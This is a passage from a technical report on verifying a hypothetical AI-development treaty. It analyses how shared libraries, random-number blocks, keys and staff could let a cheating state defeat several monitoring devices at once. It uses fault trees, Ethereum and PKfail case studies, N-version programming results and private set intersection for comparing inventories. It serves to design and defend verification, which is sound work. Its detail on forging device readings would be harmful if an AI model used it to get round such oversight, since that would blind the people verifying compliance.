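| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Inventories that each list 80% of components would show only about half of the three-way overlaps in full. The last row is closer to what tools achieve when they analyse finished programs. Inconsistent names hide more overlaps. If an inventory lists a component with probability 0.9 and gives it a recognisable name with probability 0.9, the effective recall is 0.81, and the chance of seeing the full three-way overlap falls to 0.53.

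Most of the missed three-way overlaps would still appear as two-way overlaps, at least when recall is high. An analyst who finds L in the processor and the tap should therefore search the sensor for it, even if the sensor's inventory doesn't list it. If a component appears in only one list, the analyst has no such sign that it is shared, so the laboratory should search all the devices for every security-related component on any list.

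Joining the inventories can't reveal a shared component that is missing from all of them. If each inventory has a recall of 0.8 and omissions are independent, this happens to fewer than one in a hundred shared components. But omissions often have a common cause. Syft and Trivy both return empty lists when there is no lockfile. A laboratory that can't recognise copied C code in one device will probably miss it in the others, and a chip vendor that keeps its firmware secret will do so for every customer.

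In the extreme case, a component missing from one list is always missing from the other two. If each inventory still has a recall of 0.8, the component appears in all three lists with probability 0.8, compared with 0.51 if omissions were independent. The probability that it is missing from all three also rises, from 0.008 to 0.2, a factor of 25. The lists agree more closely than independent lists would, even though they are more likely to all omit the same component, so agreement between inventories is weak evidence that they are complete.

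The parties could measure how strongly omissions are correlated by reusing the recall test with 40 hidden components. They would put the same components in test firmware for all three devices and count how many the laboratory misses in all three. With a recall of 0.8, independent omissions would leave fewer than one of the 40 missing from all the lists on average, while fully correlated omissions would leave eight. If the result was close to eight, running the same tools again would find few of the missing components, and the laboratory would need a different method or access to the build records.

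A Prover that hides a component will hide it in every inventory it can influence, so deliberate omissions are correlated across inventories. Zhai anticipated a milder version, in which cloud providers declare only some of their components to look more independent than their competitors.

### Shared libraries in Ethereum's programs

Ethereum, a public blockchain that thousands of computers maintain together, shows how much supposedly separate programs can have in common. Its developers support several independently written programs, or clients, for running it. Ethereum's page on *client diversity* explains that if the computers are spread evenly across many clients, a single problem is unlikely to affect most of them. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024) argues that separate implementations are less likely to have the same vulnerabilities.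 The reasoning for using several verification layers is similar.

Soto-Valero, Monperrus and Baudry (2022), in *The Multibillion Dollar Software Supply Chain of Ethereum*, tested this idea on Besu and Teku, the two main clients written in Java, which different teams developed. The researchers used a build tool to list every outside library in each client's dependency tree, counted each library once regardless of version, and compared the lists.

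| | Besu | Teku | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside libraries | 355 | 293 | 190 |
| Suppliers of those libraries | 165 | 146 | 92 |

The shared libraries made up 53.5% of Besu's total and 64.8% of Teku's. One of them was Log4j, so both clients were exposed to the Log4Shell flaw. The researchers knew of no successful attack on either client. They estimated that Besu could switch to a different logging library by changing fewer than ten files, so at least some of the overlap came from habit rather than need.

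The study probably overstates the overlap among Ethereum clients in general, because programs in the same language tend to use the same libraries. Besu and Teku also weren't direct substitutes, since Besu ran the original Ethereum network and Teku ran its successor. But the comparison is quite close to the treaty problem, in which a tap and a power sensor do different jobs and may still share most of their software.

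Zhai obtained a similar range of results for database programs. Four imaginary cloud providers used Riak, MongoDB, Redis and CouchDB respectively. Zhai divided the number of packages that two providers shared by the number of distinct packages they had between them. The result was 0.14 for MongoDB and CouchDB and 0.51 for Riak and MongoDB. By the same measure, the result for Besu and Teku is 190 ÷ 458, or 0.41.

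These figures aren't strictly comparable because the matching rules differed. INDaaS identified software packages by name and version, according to Wright's (2015) slides, *Heading off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*. Two releases of one library therefore counted as different in Zhai's test but would have counted as the same in the Ethereum study. A single score is also a poor guide for a treaty body. If a tap and a sensor had 500 distinct components between them and shared only L, they would score 0.002, even though that one library might be enough to forge both devices' readings.

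The results also go out of date quickly. In one year, Besu gained 127 outside libraries and Teku gained 79. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that a check before installation, like the one INDaaS performs, can't detect problems that later updates introduce, and proposes repeating the check at each important change. A treaty body should likewise rebuild the merged graph before it approves any update to a device.

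A limited search found no later study that repeats the comparison for other Ethereum clients. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021), which examined four clients, had already called for the necessary data by recommending that each team keep an SBOM of its direct and indirect dependencies. It also argued that client diversity was worth having despite the larger amount of code.

More recently, *SpecTrum* (2026) tested the five major clients for the part of Ethereum that agrees on new blocks, and found 27 cases where their results differed. Each client is written in a different programming language, which should reduce the number of libraries they share. But this kind of test detects disagreement, and clients that contain the same faulty library may all give the same wrong answer.

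Programs in different languages can still share a library, because programmers often write *bindings*, short pieces of code that let a program in one language use a library in another. zkSecurity's *Audit of PeerDAS KZG libraries* covered c-kzg-4844, a cryptographic library that Ethereum's developers maintain in C, and its bindings. Ethereum clients that have no Java, Go or Rust packages in common could still call the same C code through bindings like these. Cryptographic libraries are especially likely to be shared this way because they are difficult to write safely and few teams want to write their own, so an analyst comparing a tap and a power sensor should look for them first.

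## Judging whether a shared component can defeat several layers

All three devices in the example contain library L and design block R, but this overlap endangers the treaty only if a flaw in L or R would help someone defeat those devices. To help decide this, an analyst can use a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that make a whole system fail. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey, *Fault Tree Analysis*.

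### From overlaps to minimal cut sets

The analyst starts with the failure the parties want to prevent, called the *top event*, and works down through its causes. Suppose the top event is that the Prover runs a forbidden training job in a known data centre and no technical layer reports it. This happens only if the security processor, the tap and the power sensor all miss the job, so an AND gate joins these three failures. Each device can miss the job for any of several reasons, so an OR gate joins the causes below each device. A complete analysis would add the three personnel-based layers under the AND gate and include a separate tree for each of the four things the Verifier must establish.

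NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recommends moving down one immediate cause at a time, since an analyst who skips a step can miss a cause. It also warns that people make fault trees too deep more often than too shallow. A tree that showed every library in the tap would be unreadable. With the merged graph, the analyst can draw only the shared components individually and combine everything else in each device into one cause. Below, these combined causes are p for the processor, t for the tap and s for the sensor. E is the secure element in both the tap and the sensor.

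```
job unreported   =  processor fails AND tap fails AND sensor fails
processor fails  =  L OR R OR p
tap fails        =  L OR R OR E OR t
sensor fails     =  L OR R OR E OR s
```

A *cut set* is a group of causes that together produce the top event. It is *minimal* if removing any member would stop the group from producing that event. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst substitutes the last three lines into the first, writes out every combination, and deletes each one that contains a smaller cut set. For example, L and t together would defeat the system, but the pair is not minimal because L alone is enough. The four minimal cut sets are {L}, {R}, {E, p} and {p, t, s}.

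The system was meant to need three separate failures, as in {p, t, s}, but on this first analysis one flaw in L or one in R would be enough. If the analyst had used only the makers' top-level lists, every minimal cut set would have had at least two members, and the analysis would have missed these single points of failure. Inconsistent names cause the same mistake. NASA warns that if one component's failure has two names under an AND gate, the calculation will count it as two failures.

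The number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that finding only the small ones is often enough. A treaty analyst could stop at sets with one or two members, since a cheater would probably look for those first.

### What L and R do in each device

The tree above treats "L fails" as a single event that defeats every device containing L. But a library can fail in several ways, and NASA's first ground rule is to state precisely what the fault is and under what conditions it occurs. So for each device, the analyst needs to know whether the component handles evidence or keys, whether the Prover can reach it, and whether anyone would notice its failure. The table gives invented answers for L.

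| Device | What L does there | How the Prover could reach it | What the Verifier would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security processor | Signs records of the chip's work | Through programs on the same AI chip | Nothing, if the forged signatures are valid |
| Network tap | Computes fingerprints of traffic, which E then signs | By choosing the traffic that the tap copies | Nothing, if the false fingerprints match the declared work |
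| Power sensor | Encrypts the link to the analysis computer; E signs the readings | By sending messages over that link | A broken link, but not plausible false readings |

An error in L's signature code would defeat only the processor, because E makes the signatures in the other two devices. An error in the fingerprint code could affect both the processor and the tap, since most signature methods fingerprint a message before signing it. The most dangerous flaw would let an attacker run their own code inside any program that contains L. In the sensor, that code could change the power readings before E signed them.

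The analyst should therefore replace the single event "L fails" with these three events. Only the last is a minimal cut set by itself, and only if the Prover can send messages to the sensor. If the parties gave the sensor a link that could transmit but not receive, the Prover would need another way in, and the parties could remove {L} from the list of minimal cut sets without changing the library.

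R is more worrying, although it might be only one line in a hardware inventory. If its random numbers are predictable, the Prover could work out the signing keys of all three devices without ever touching them. With those keys, the Prover could use its control of the cables in its own data centre to replace the real readings with forged ones that have valid signatures. R matters much less if the parties generate the keys elsewhere and load them into the devices. It may still matter then, because some signature methods need a new random number for every signature and reveal the key if that number is predictable.

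A flaw that only crashes the devices will not hide a training job if the Verifier treats missing data as an alarm. But if all three devices stop at once, the Prover can blame a bug in L and train during the outage. The treaty should therefore specify what happens during an outage, for example that the AI chips must also stop.

### How much one shared flaw matters

Suppose that each of three layers misses a violation with probability 0.1, but that if the Prover knows of a shared flaw, every layer with that flaw misses the violation. The table shows the probability that all three layers miss it.

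| Situation | Calculation | Result | Compared with no shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared flaw | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 | |
| Flaw with probability 0.02 in all three layers | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 | 0.021 | 21 times as high |
| The same flaw in only two layers | 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 times as high |

When every layer has the same flaw, improving each layer separately hardly helps. If each layer's own chance of missing the violation fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the chance that all the layers miss it would fall only from 0.021 to 0.020. Adding a fourth layer without the shared component would reduce that chance to about 0.002.

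The effect is larger for more reliable components. NASA gives the example of three parts that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion uses. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the rate of joint failure rises 10,000-fold, to one in 100,000.

The 1% in that example is a *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures that also affect its duplicates. Engineers estimate it from records of past failures, which exist for pumps and valves but not for treaty verification devices. Testing cannot easily replace these records. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure probabilities that life-critical software needs, and that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are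 independent at that level either.

An attacker makes the estimate harder still. The 0.02 in the table is the probability that the Prover knows a usable flaw that the Verifier has not found. A pump fails by chance, but the Prover can use a flaw it knows about whenever it likes. The probability also grows with time, reaching about 0.18 over ten years if it is 0.02 in each year and the years are independent.

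The parties could roughly estimate how many flaws remain in L by hiring two teams to search it separately. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

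No method will produce a shared-flaw probability that both parties have good reason to believe, so they should try a range of values and see whether their decision changes. For example, raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.1 raises the combined probability of failure from 0.002 to 0.101. The parties are more likely to agree on the list of minimal cut sets, because it requires no probabilities.

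### Programs that fail together without sharing code

Even the figure of 0.001 depends on the assumption that layers with no parts in common fail independently. The best-known test of this assumption concerns *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task and the system uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before the experiment began.

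The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

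Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They argued that the programs were small, that the students who wrote them had followed no strict development method, and that 200 tests were too few. In their own later experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults but never tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. They also noted that the critics' 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which left less room for the programs to differ. The most persuasive part of the reply is the NASA-led work in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a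 strategy for improving reliability*, whose team included one of the critics. The team used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the critics' own, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Using separate programs can still reduce failures. In the original experiment, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 17 times lower. Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for their problem, and that reliability estimates that assume independence could be too optimistic.

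AI systems have since made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages, and got a similar result. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs used the wrong circle in the same geometry problem, and this mistake occurred in all three languages and with several of the agents. Majority voting by three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

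*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. Voting among versions achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the versions. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes will not necessarily be independent.

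These experiments overstate the problem for whole verification layers, because a tap and a power sensor do different jobs. They match the cryptographic code much more closely. If the makers replaced L with three separately written libraries, all three would implement the same signature standard, and their programmers could make mistakes on the same difficult passage. The inventories would show no overlap even if the libraries shared an error as a result.

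### What a parts list leaves out

An ordinary inventory omits several common causes, including shared mistakes and shared cryptographic keys. A case from 2024 shows how widely one key can spread. Most PCs and servers start with firmware based on a standard called UEFI. Its secure boot feature relies on a master key, the Platform Key, which each device maker is supposed to generate for itself. The firmware supplier American Megatrends International (AMI) included a test key named "DO NOT TRUST" in the code it gave to device makers, and many of them shipped products with that key despite its name.

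Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reported that untrusted test keys affected almost 900 devices. The security firm scanned tens of thousands of firmware images from the past decade and found such a key in more than 10% of them. It found 22 keys in all, in firmware dating from May 2012 to June 2024. The private half of one AMI key leaked when somebody, apparently an employee of a contract manufacturer, published it on GitHub in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone who has this private key and access to an affected device can make the device run malicious code at start-up, even with secure boot on.

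Besides ordinary PCs, the problem affected medical devices, cash machines and voting machines, according to *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024). Users uploaded 10,095 firmware images to Binarly's free scanner in the first two months, and 791 of them (7.8%) contained an untrusted key. The users chose what to upload, so this percentage does not describe devices in general. The most common key in the uploads was the leaked one.

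No automatic check stopped a test key called "DO NOT TRUST" from reaching customers. AMI told CERT/CC that it provided test keys for development, not production (*Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature*, 2024). Another firmware supplier, Phoenix Technologies, said that all independent firmware vendors had had this problem at some time.

If the analysis computers for the tap and the sensor both had the leaked key, the Prover could replace the software on both. This could happen even if the computers had different brands, boards and processor types, since Binarly found the problem on both of the main processor families. An inventory that listed the fingerprint of every trusted key would reveal this overlap immediately. The analyst would still have to check which key each device uses. Some Dell products, for example, were safe because a module in their firmware installed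 Dell's own keys.

Other common causes need their own entries in the fault tree. The examples below are inferences for the three devices.

| Common cause | How it could affect several layers | Where an analyst could look |
|---|---|---|
| Update server | One intruder sends altered firmware to the tap and the sensor | Update settings and contracts |
| Configuration | Both devices accept the same outside certificate or default password | Configuration files read from the devices |
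| Clock | Both devices get the time from one source, so false times still agree | Network settings |
| Specification | Both makers implement the same mistaken rule | Design documents |
| Staff | One technician installs or repairs both devices | Work rosters and access logs |

Staff deserve more attention than they would usually get in a software review. NASA lists installation and maintenance errors among the main common causes of failure, and gives the example of valves that workers installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards. It recommends always giving a human error its own entry in the fault tree if the error can disable two or more components. A bribed technician should have an entry too, because one technician could also disable several components.

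Software cannot find these causes from the tree alone. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe the search as informal and reliant on experts, who look at each cut set for what its members could have in common. For {p, t, s}, the experts might find that one company maintains all three devices. They would then add that company under each device's OR gate, and it would become a minimal cut set by itself.

### Replacing, comparing or keeping a shared part

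If the parties find a component that could defeat every layer, they can replace it in some devices, use two different versions and compare their outputs, or keep it and test it thoroughly.

The parties need to replace L in only one layer, which limits the cost. The power sensor is the best choice because it handles little data and could use a slow, simple library. Suppose the new library and L each have a flaw with probability 0.02, independently of each other. The probability that all three layers miss the violation then falls from 0.021 to 0.0035. Even if the new library has a flaw with probability 0.1, the result is 0.0057, still much lower than 0.021.

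But that calculation covers only the Verifier's main worry. The Prover worries that its secrets might leak, and one flawed device is enough to leak them. With L in every device, the probability that at least one device has a flawed library is 0.02. With L in two devices and the weaker library in the third, it is about 0.12. Using different libraries makes it harder to defeat all the devices but easier to defeat at least one, so the Prover may reasonably object to a replacement that the Verifier wants. The parties could reduce this disagreement by physically preventing the sensor from reading anything secret.

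Comparing outputs works best inside a single device. Cankaya, for example, proposes taps whose parts come from different supply chains and check one another. Such a tap would raise an alarm if two processors with different libraries computed different fingerprints. The Airbus A310's flap control system ran two programs on different processors and disconnected itself if their outputs differed. Swedish railways also ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if the outputs differed. A treaty device should likewise stop and call an inspector rather than take a vote, so that the Prover would need to make both processors produce the same wrong answer.

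The drawbacks are extra cost, more false alarms, and a comparison circuit that is another critical part. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the two programs may also make the same mistake. Comparison can't protect against a flaw in R, because two good random number generators should give different results. The device can instead combine their outputs bit by bit. If the generators are separate, the combined number is unpredictable as long as either one works. The Prover and Verifier could each supply one generator.

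There are also good reasons to keep one shared part. Few people can review cryptographic code well, and three libraries would divide their time. Security researchers told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products, so even one thorough review would be an improvement. The RAND team recommends developing highly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot and similar features, then building them into leading AI chips. If the taps and sensors also used these designs, the parties could afford much better testing, but the sharing would create a new single-member cut set.

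The argument for sharing is stronger for software than for hardware. The parties can correct a flaw in L with an update, although they must do so quickly in every device. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues warn that faulty security features in AI chips could mean replacing millions of them. A shared design block therefore needs either more testing before anyone installs it or a second source of protection from the start.

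In the example, the parties might keep L in the security processor and the tap, where speed matters, and use another library in the sensor. They could keep R and add to each device a second random number generator from a different designer. They would keep E in the tap and the sensor, because defeating all three devices through E would also require a separate failure in the processor. The parties should record why they accepted each overlap and keep a tested replacement for L ready, so they do not have to choose one in a hurry after somebody finds a flaw.

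## Comparing inventories without handing them over

The search for shared components has so far relied on one analyst who can read every inventory. Rival states may not agree on such a person, and each has good reasons not to send its inventories to the other. A state that receives the full inventory of a network tap can check which libraries the tap shares with a power sensor, but it can also look up every published flaw in those libraries and try each one on the tap.

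*zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment in which even a minimal SBOM helped attackers write working exploits, with a success rate of 77%. Inventories also reveal business secrets. A machine learning framework on the list may show what a company is developing (Nguyen, Rupprecht and colleagues, *TrustBOM*, 2026), and customers could use the list to bypass the company and buy directly from its suppliers (Castiglione, Ebrahimi and Khakpour, *VeriSBOM*, 2026). Cisco treats its SBOMs as "proprietary and confidential". In a survey for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023), 76.9% of practitioners agreed that controlled access would become the norm for proprietary software.

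In a treaty, the result of the comparison is sensitive too. A Prover who sees which components occur in several layers learns which few are worth attacking. The parties should therefore compare designs before they manufacture the devices, while they can still replace a shared part.

### When openness is safer

There is a respectable argument for publishing everything. Cryptographers designing a system usually assume that an attacker knows every detail except the keys. Once a hostile state has taken a device apart, keeping its parts list secret no longer protects it, and until then secrecy mostly hinders independent researchers who might have reported flaws. The RAND team's preference for open, mutually vetted designs fits this argument.

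Openness is the stronger choice for taps and power sensors. They sit in the Prover's data centre, and the Prover will want to check them for spying functions before it lets them in, so hiding their inventories from it would gain the Verifier very little. The devices are also simple enough that public review could cover most of their code.

Secrecy makes more sense for the Verifier's analysis computers, if these are on the Verifier's territory. The Prover cannot inspect them there, and they probably run a lot of ordinary software, in which researchers regularly find new flaws. Keeping the exact software versions secret gives the Verifier some time to install updates.

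AI chips are the hardest case because their designers have valuable trade secrets and often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip. But if the chip comes from the Prover's side, the Prover knows what it contains, so keeping the inventory secret hides overlaps only from the Verifier. The Verifier needs a way to check for overlaps even if the designer won't publish the inventory.

### Five ways to compare

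| Option | Who sees the full lists | What the parties learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mutual disclosure | Both parties | Everything | Each list can guide an attack |
| Jointly trusted analyst | The analyst | What the analyst reports | Someone may bribe or hack the analyst |
| Closed room | Inspectors, during the visit | The agreed findings, and whatever they remember | Memory and hidden recording devices |
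| Redacted inventories | Only each list's owner | The visible entries | Hidden entries may be shared |
| Private set intersection | Only each list's owner | The shared entries, or how many there are | False lists and inconsistent names |

With full disclosure, both parties can do the whole analysis themselves, including the slow review of doubtful names and the search for minimal cut sets. A jointly trusted analyst can do the same work and report only the overlaps. This role suits an international body with its own laboratory, but holding the parts lists of every layer would make that body an obvious target for spies.

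The two sides meet in a closed room, each with its inventory on a computer that has no network connection. Inspectors from both sides compare the lists, agree on a written result, and leave all notes and equipment behind. They can ask about odd entries, which is an advantage over any cryptographic protocol. However, an inspector may well remember details from the other side's list, such as an outdated library on a chip.

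A digital version would replace the inspectors with a program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running an agreed audit program inside protected hardware, which signs the verdict without revealing the audited source code or finished program to the verifier. The verdict covers only what the audit program examines. If that program doesn't trace dependencies, it will miss shared libraries, and a library the device loads while running can change without altering the audited file. Both parties must also trust the maker of the protected hardware, which could be the company that made the chip under audit.

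Redaction is the easiest option to introduce because companies already do it. But the analyst must count each withheld entry as "unknown". The entries a chip designer most wants to hide, such as its random number generator, are also among those the Verifier most needs to compare.

### Why hashed names don't stay secret

A simple but imperfect method is for each party to hash every component's name and exchange only the hashes. Equal names give equal hashes, so the parties could find their overlaps, and nobody can reverse a hash function to recover a name.

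Hashing component names does little to hide them, because most of the names are public. An attacker can download the names of all packages in a public collection, hash each one, and look for matches in the partner's list. Castiglione and colleagues consider a collection of a million packages with about 100 versions each. An ordinary computer can compute ten million hashes a second, so it could hash all 100 million entries in about ten seconds. Chip part numbers are just as easy to guess, because they come from published catalogues. Only private names, such as those of a company's internal modules, would stay hidden, and two makers are unlikely to have those in common.

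Adding a secret number to each name before hashing doesn't help. If both parties use the same number, either can still hash guessed names and check them against the other's list. If they use different numbers, the same component gets different hashes, so the comparison misses it.

Hashing the whole inventory is safer than hashing each entry separately, especially with a long random number added, because an attacker would have to guess every entry at once. *Trust in Software Supply Chains* (2023) uses such a hash in a scheme that gives customers information only when they need it, for example after somebody finds a critical flaw. The hash can't reveal overlaps between inventories, but it prevents the owner from changing the list later without being detected.

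### Private set intersection

*Private set intersection* is a cryptographic protocol that lets parties learn which items their lists have in common, or only how many, and nothing else. One version uses *commutative* encryption, in which encrypting a message with Alice's key and then Bob's gives the same result as using Bob's key first.

Raising a number to two secret powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose the name of library L hashes to 5, Alice's key is 3 and Bob's is 7. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If Alice starts, she computes 5³ = 125, which leaves 10, and Bob then computes 10⁷, which leaves 14. If Bob starts, his 5⁷ leaves 17, and Alice's 17³ also leaves 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the keys.

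The comparison then has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob convert their component names to an agreed form and hash each one.
2. Each encrypts the hashes with their own secret key, shuffles them, and sends them to the other.
3. Each encrypts and shuffles the list they received, and sends it back.
4. They put the two doubly encrypted lists side by side and count the numbers that appear in both.

Guessing component names no longer works as it did with plain hashes, because Alice cannot produce the doubly encrypted form of a name without Bob's key. The shuffling hides which components match, so the parties learn only the number of matches and the lengths of the lists. If Bob returned Alice's list unshuffled, she could tell which of her components he also has. A treaty would probably need the unshuffled version eventually, because the parties must know which library they share before they can replace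 it.

Encryption also makes inconsistent names a worse problem, because two spellings of one component produce unrelated numbers and no human reviewer can see that the names look alike. The parties would have to agree on a table of equivalent names in advance. They could also enter each component several times, for example by exact version, by name without the version, and by file hash, and compare each kind of entry separately.

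### INDaaS

Zhai's cloud auditing system, INDaaS, is the closest to a working example. Zhai developed it with Ruichuan Chen, David Isaac Wolinsky and Bryan Ford, and they presented it at OSDI, an operating systems conference, in 2014. A customer who wants to store data with two cloud providers asks an auditing agent whether the two are independent. Each provider collects data about its own systems, and the providers then either give this data to the agent or compare their lists privately.

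The prototype collected data with existing tools. NSDMiner inferred network dependencies from traffic, lshw read each computer's hardware configuration, and apt-rdepends listed the packages that each program needed. A person still had to specify which programs to examine. Power supplies can also be shared dependencies, as when a storm in Dublin cut power to both Amazon's and Microsoft's local data centres, but the team found no systematic way to collect data on them. A treaty body would likewise miss a power supply shared by a tap and a power sensor if neither device's inventory listed it.

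#### Auditing with full access

An agent that can read all the data searches it for cut sets, which Zhai calls risk groups. An exact method finds every minimal risk group but becomes very slow on large networks. A faster method simulates random combinations of component failures and records which ones stop the service. For a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, the exact method took 1,046 minutes, while the random method found 92% of the minimal risk groups in 90 minutes.

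Missing 8% of the groups may be acceptable for a cloud company, but a treaty body shouldn't accept it if the missing groups could include a single shared library. It probably wouldn't have to, because a few verification devices have far fewer parts than a data centre.

One case study used the layout of a real data centre to choose two racks of servers for a replicated service. Only 27 of the 190 possible pairs had no unexpected shared dependency, so an operator choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking one of them. INDaaS recommended one of the 27. For the storage service whose two virtual machines were on the same server, it recommended putting them on separate servers.

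#### Auditing in private

For providers that won't share their data, INDaaS uses the commutative protocol described above. With three or more providers, they pass each list around a ring until every provider has encrypted and shuffled it. If a component occurs several times in one list, the provider numbers the copies so that each counts separately.

The result is the *Jaccard similarity*, J, which is the score that Zhai used for the database programs (shared components divided by distinct ones).

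Suppose a tap and a power sensor each have 40 components, and 10 are in both lists. Together they have 40 + 40 − 10 = 70 distinct components, so J = 10 ÷ 70, or about 0.14. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Zhai notes that people usually treat scores of 0.75 or more as a sign of significant correlation. That threshold is useless for a treaty because a single shared library can matter more than the score.

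Zhai also compared the four database programs three at a time and got scores from 0.11 to 0.15. A three-way score counts only the components that all three programs share, so it can be low even when two of them share many more. MongoDB, Redis and CouchDB had the lowest three-way score, 0.11, but two of them scored 0.35 as a pair. A treaty body with three technical layers should therefore compare every pair as well as all three together.

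For very long lists, INDaaS can estimate the score from a sample using MinHash. The typical error is about one over the square root of the number of hash functions, so 10,000 hash functions give an error of around 0.01. A treaty body should not use this option, because a sample could easily miss the one component that matters.

Speed is not a serious obstacle. With three providers and 100,000 components in each list, the private protocol took about 200 seconds of computing per provider. An alternative protocol using a different kind of encryption was slower by a few orders of magnitude. For lists of 10,000 components, the private comparison took less than twice as long as the random method with full access. The prototype used 1,024-bit keys and the MD5 hash function, both too weak for a treaty today. Stronger replacements would make it slower, but verification devices should have much shorter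 lists.

Comparing inventories privately has a bigger drawback in lost detail than in added time. The private version compares flat lists and ignores how the components depend on one another, so it can't show whether a device has a backup for a shared part. The parties would still need a fault tree to judge whether an overlap matters.

#### Whom INDaaS trusts

Zhai assumes that the providers and the agent are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol and don't collude, but may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Zhai considers this realistic for cloud companies, but it is much less realistic for a state that intends to break a treaty, particularly if its chip companies are helping it.

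Zhai suggests two safeguards against providers leaving components off their lists. Security chips could attest that each provider is running the protocol as agreed. Or providers could sign and keep the data they used, so that an authority similar to a tax office could occasionally check it. No such authority has power over rival states, so a treaty would have to create one or give the job to joint inspection teams.

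### Newer ways to reveal part of an inventory

Sorger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied private set intersection for sharing SBOMs. Recent research has usually aimed instead to let a supplier answer a customer's questions without showing the whole SBOM.

*Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues, 2025) describes Petra, a system that arranges an SBOM as a tree and encrypts chosen parts so that only people with certain attributes, such as membership of a named organisation, can read them. A hash computed over the whole tree exposes later changes, even to encrypted parts. This added about 13% to storage, and encryption and decryption took two seconds at most. A treaty could use Petra to show chip entries to a joint laboratory but not to either government. However, a central service hands out the keys, so both states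 would have to trust whoever runs it. Petra also doesn't check whether the SBOM is complete or accurate.

Other systems use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a supplier prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The supplier publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the contents of the list without showing them, and can then prove that a particular component is or isn't on the list.

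| System | What the supplier proves | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkSBOM | A named component is present or absent | Under 0.01 seconds to make a proof for a list of up to 1,000 components |
| TrustBOM | Named components are absent | About 0.9 seconds and 0.1 MB per component |
| VeriSBOM | Every listed package comes from an official collection and meets a policy | 13.6 seconds for 60 dependencies; 13 KB per proof |

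The time and money needed would hardly matter to a treaty body. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that, at market prices for rented computing, proving that all 214,233 vulnerable entries for npm, the JavaScript collection, are absent would take 53 hours and cost about $37. Checking 40 components from a tap against a chip's inventory would take about 36 seconds.

The larger problem is that zkSBOM and TrustBOM hide only one side's list. To ask whether the AI chip contains library L, the Verifier must name L, so after 40 such questions the Prover knows 40 components that the Verifier cares about. This is acceptable if the Verifier has already published the tap's inventory, but not if the questions concern the Verifier's analysis computers. Private set intersection protects both lists.

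VeriSBOM avoids individual questions by having an auditor mark each package in a public collection as acceptable or not. The parties could tell the auditor to reject any package that another layer uses, but the auditor would then have to know that layer's components. The system also relies on a trustworthy collection and an honest auditor, and it can't verify code that isn't in a collection, such as a chip vendor's private firmware.

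A proof of absence can also be true but misleading, because TrustBOM looks for an exact Package-URL, normally with a version number. A chip that contains release 5.2.1 of a library can pass a test for release 5.2.0 even if both have the same flaw, and a chip that contains a renamed copy of the library would pass a test for any release.

### What a dishonest state could do

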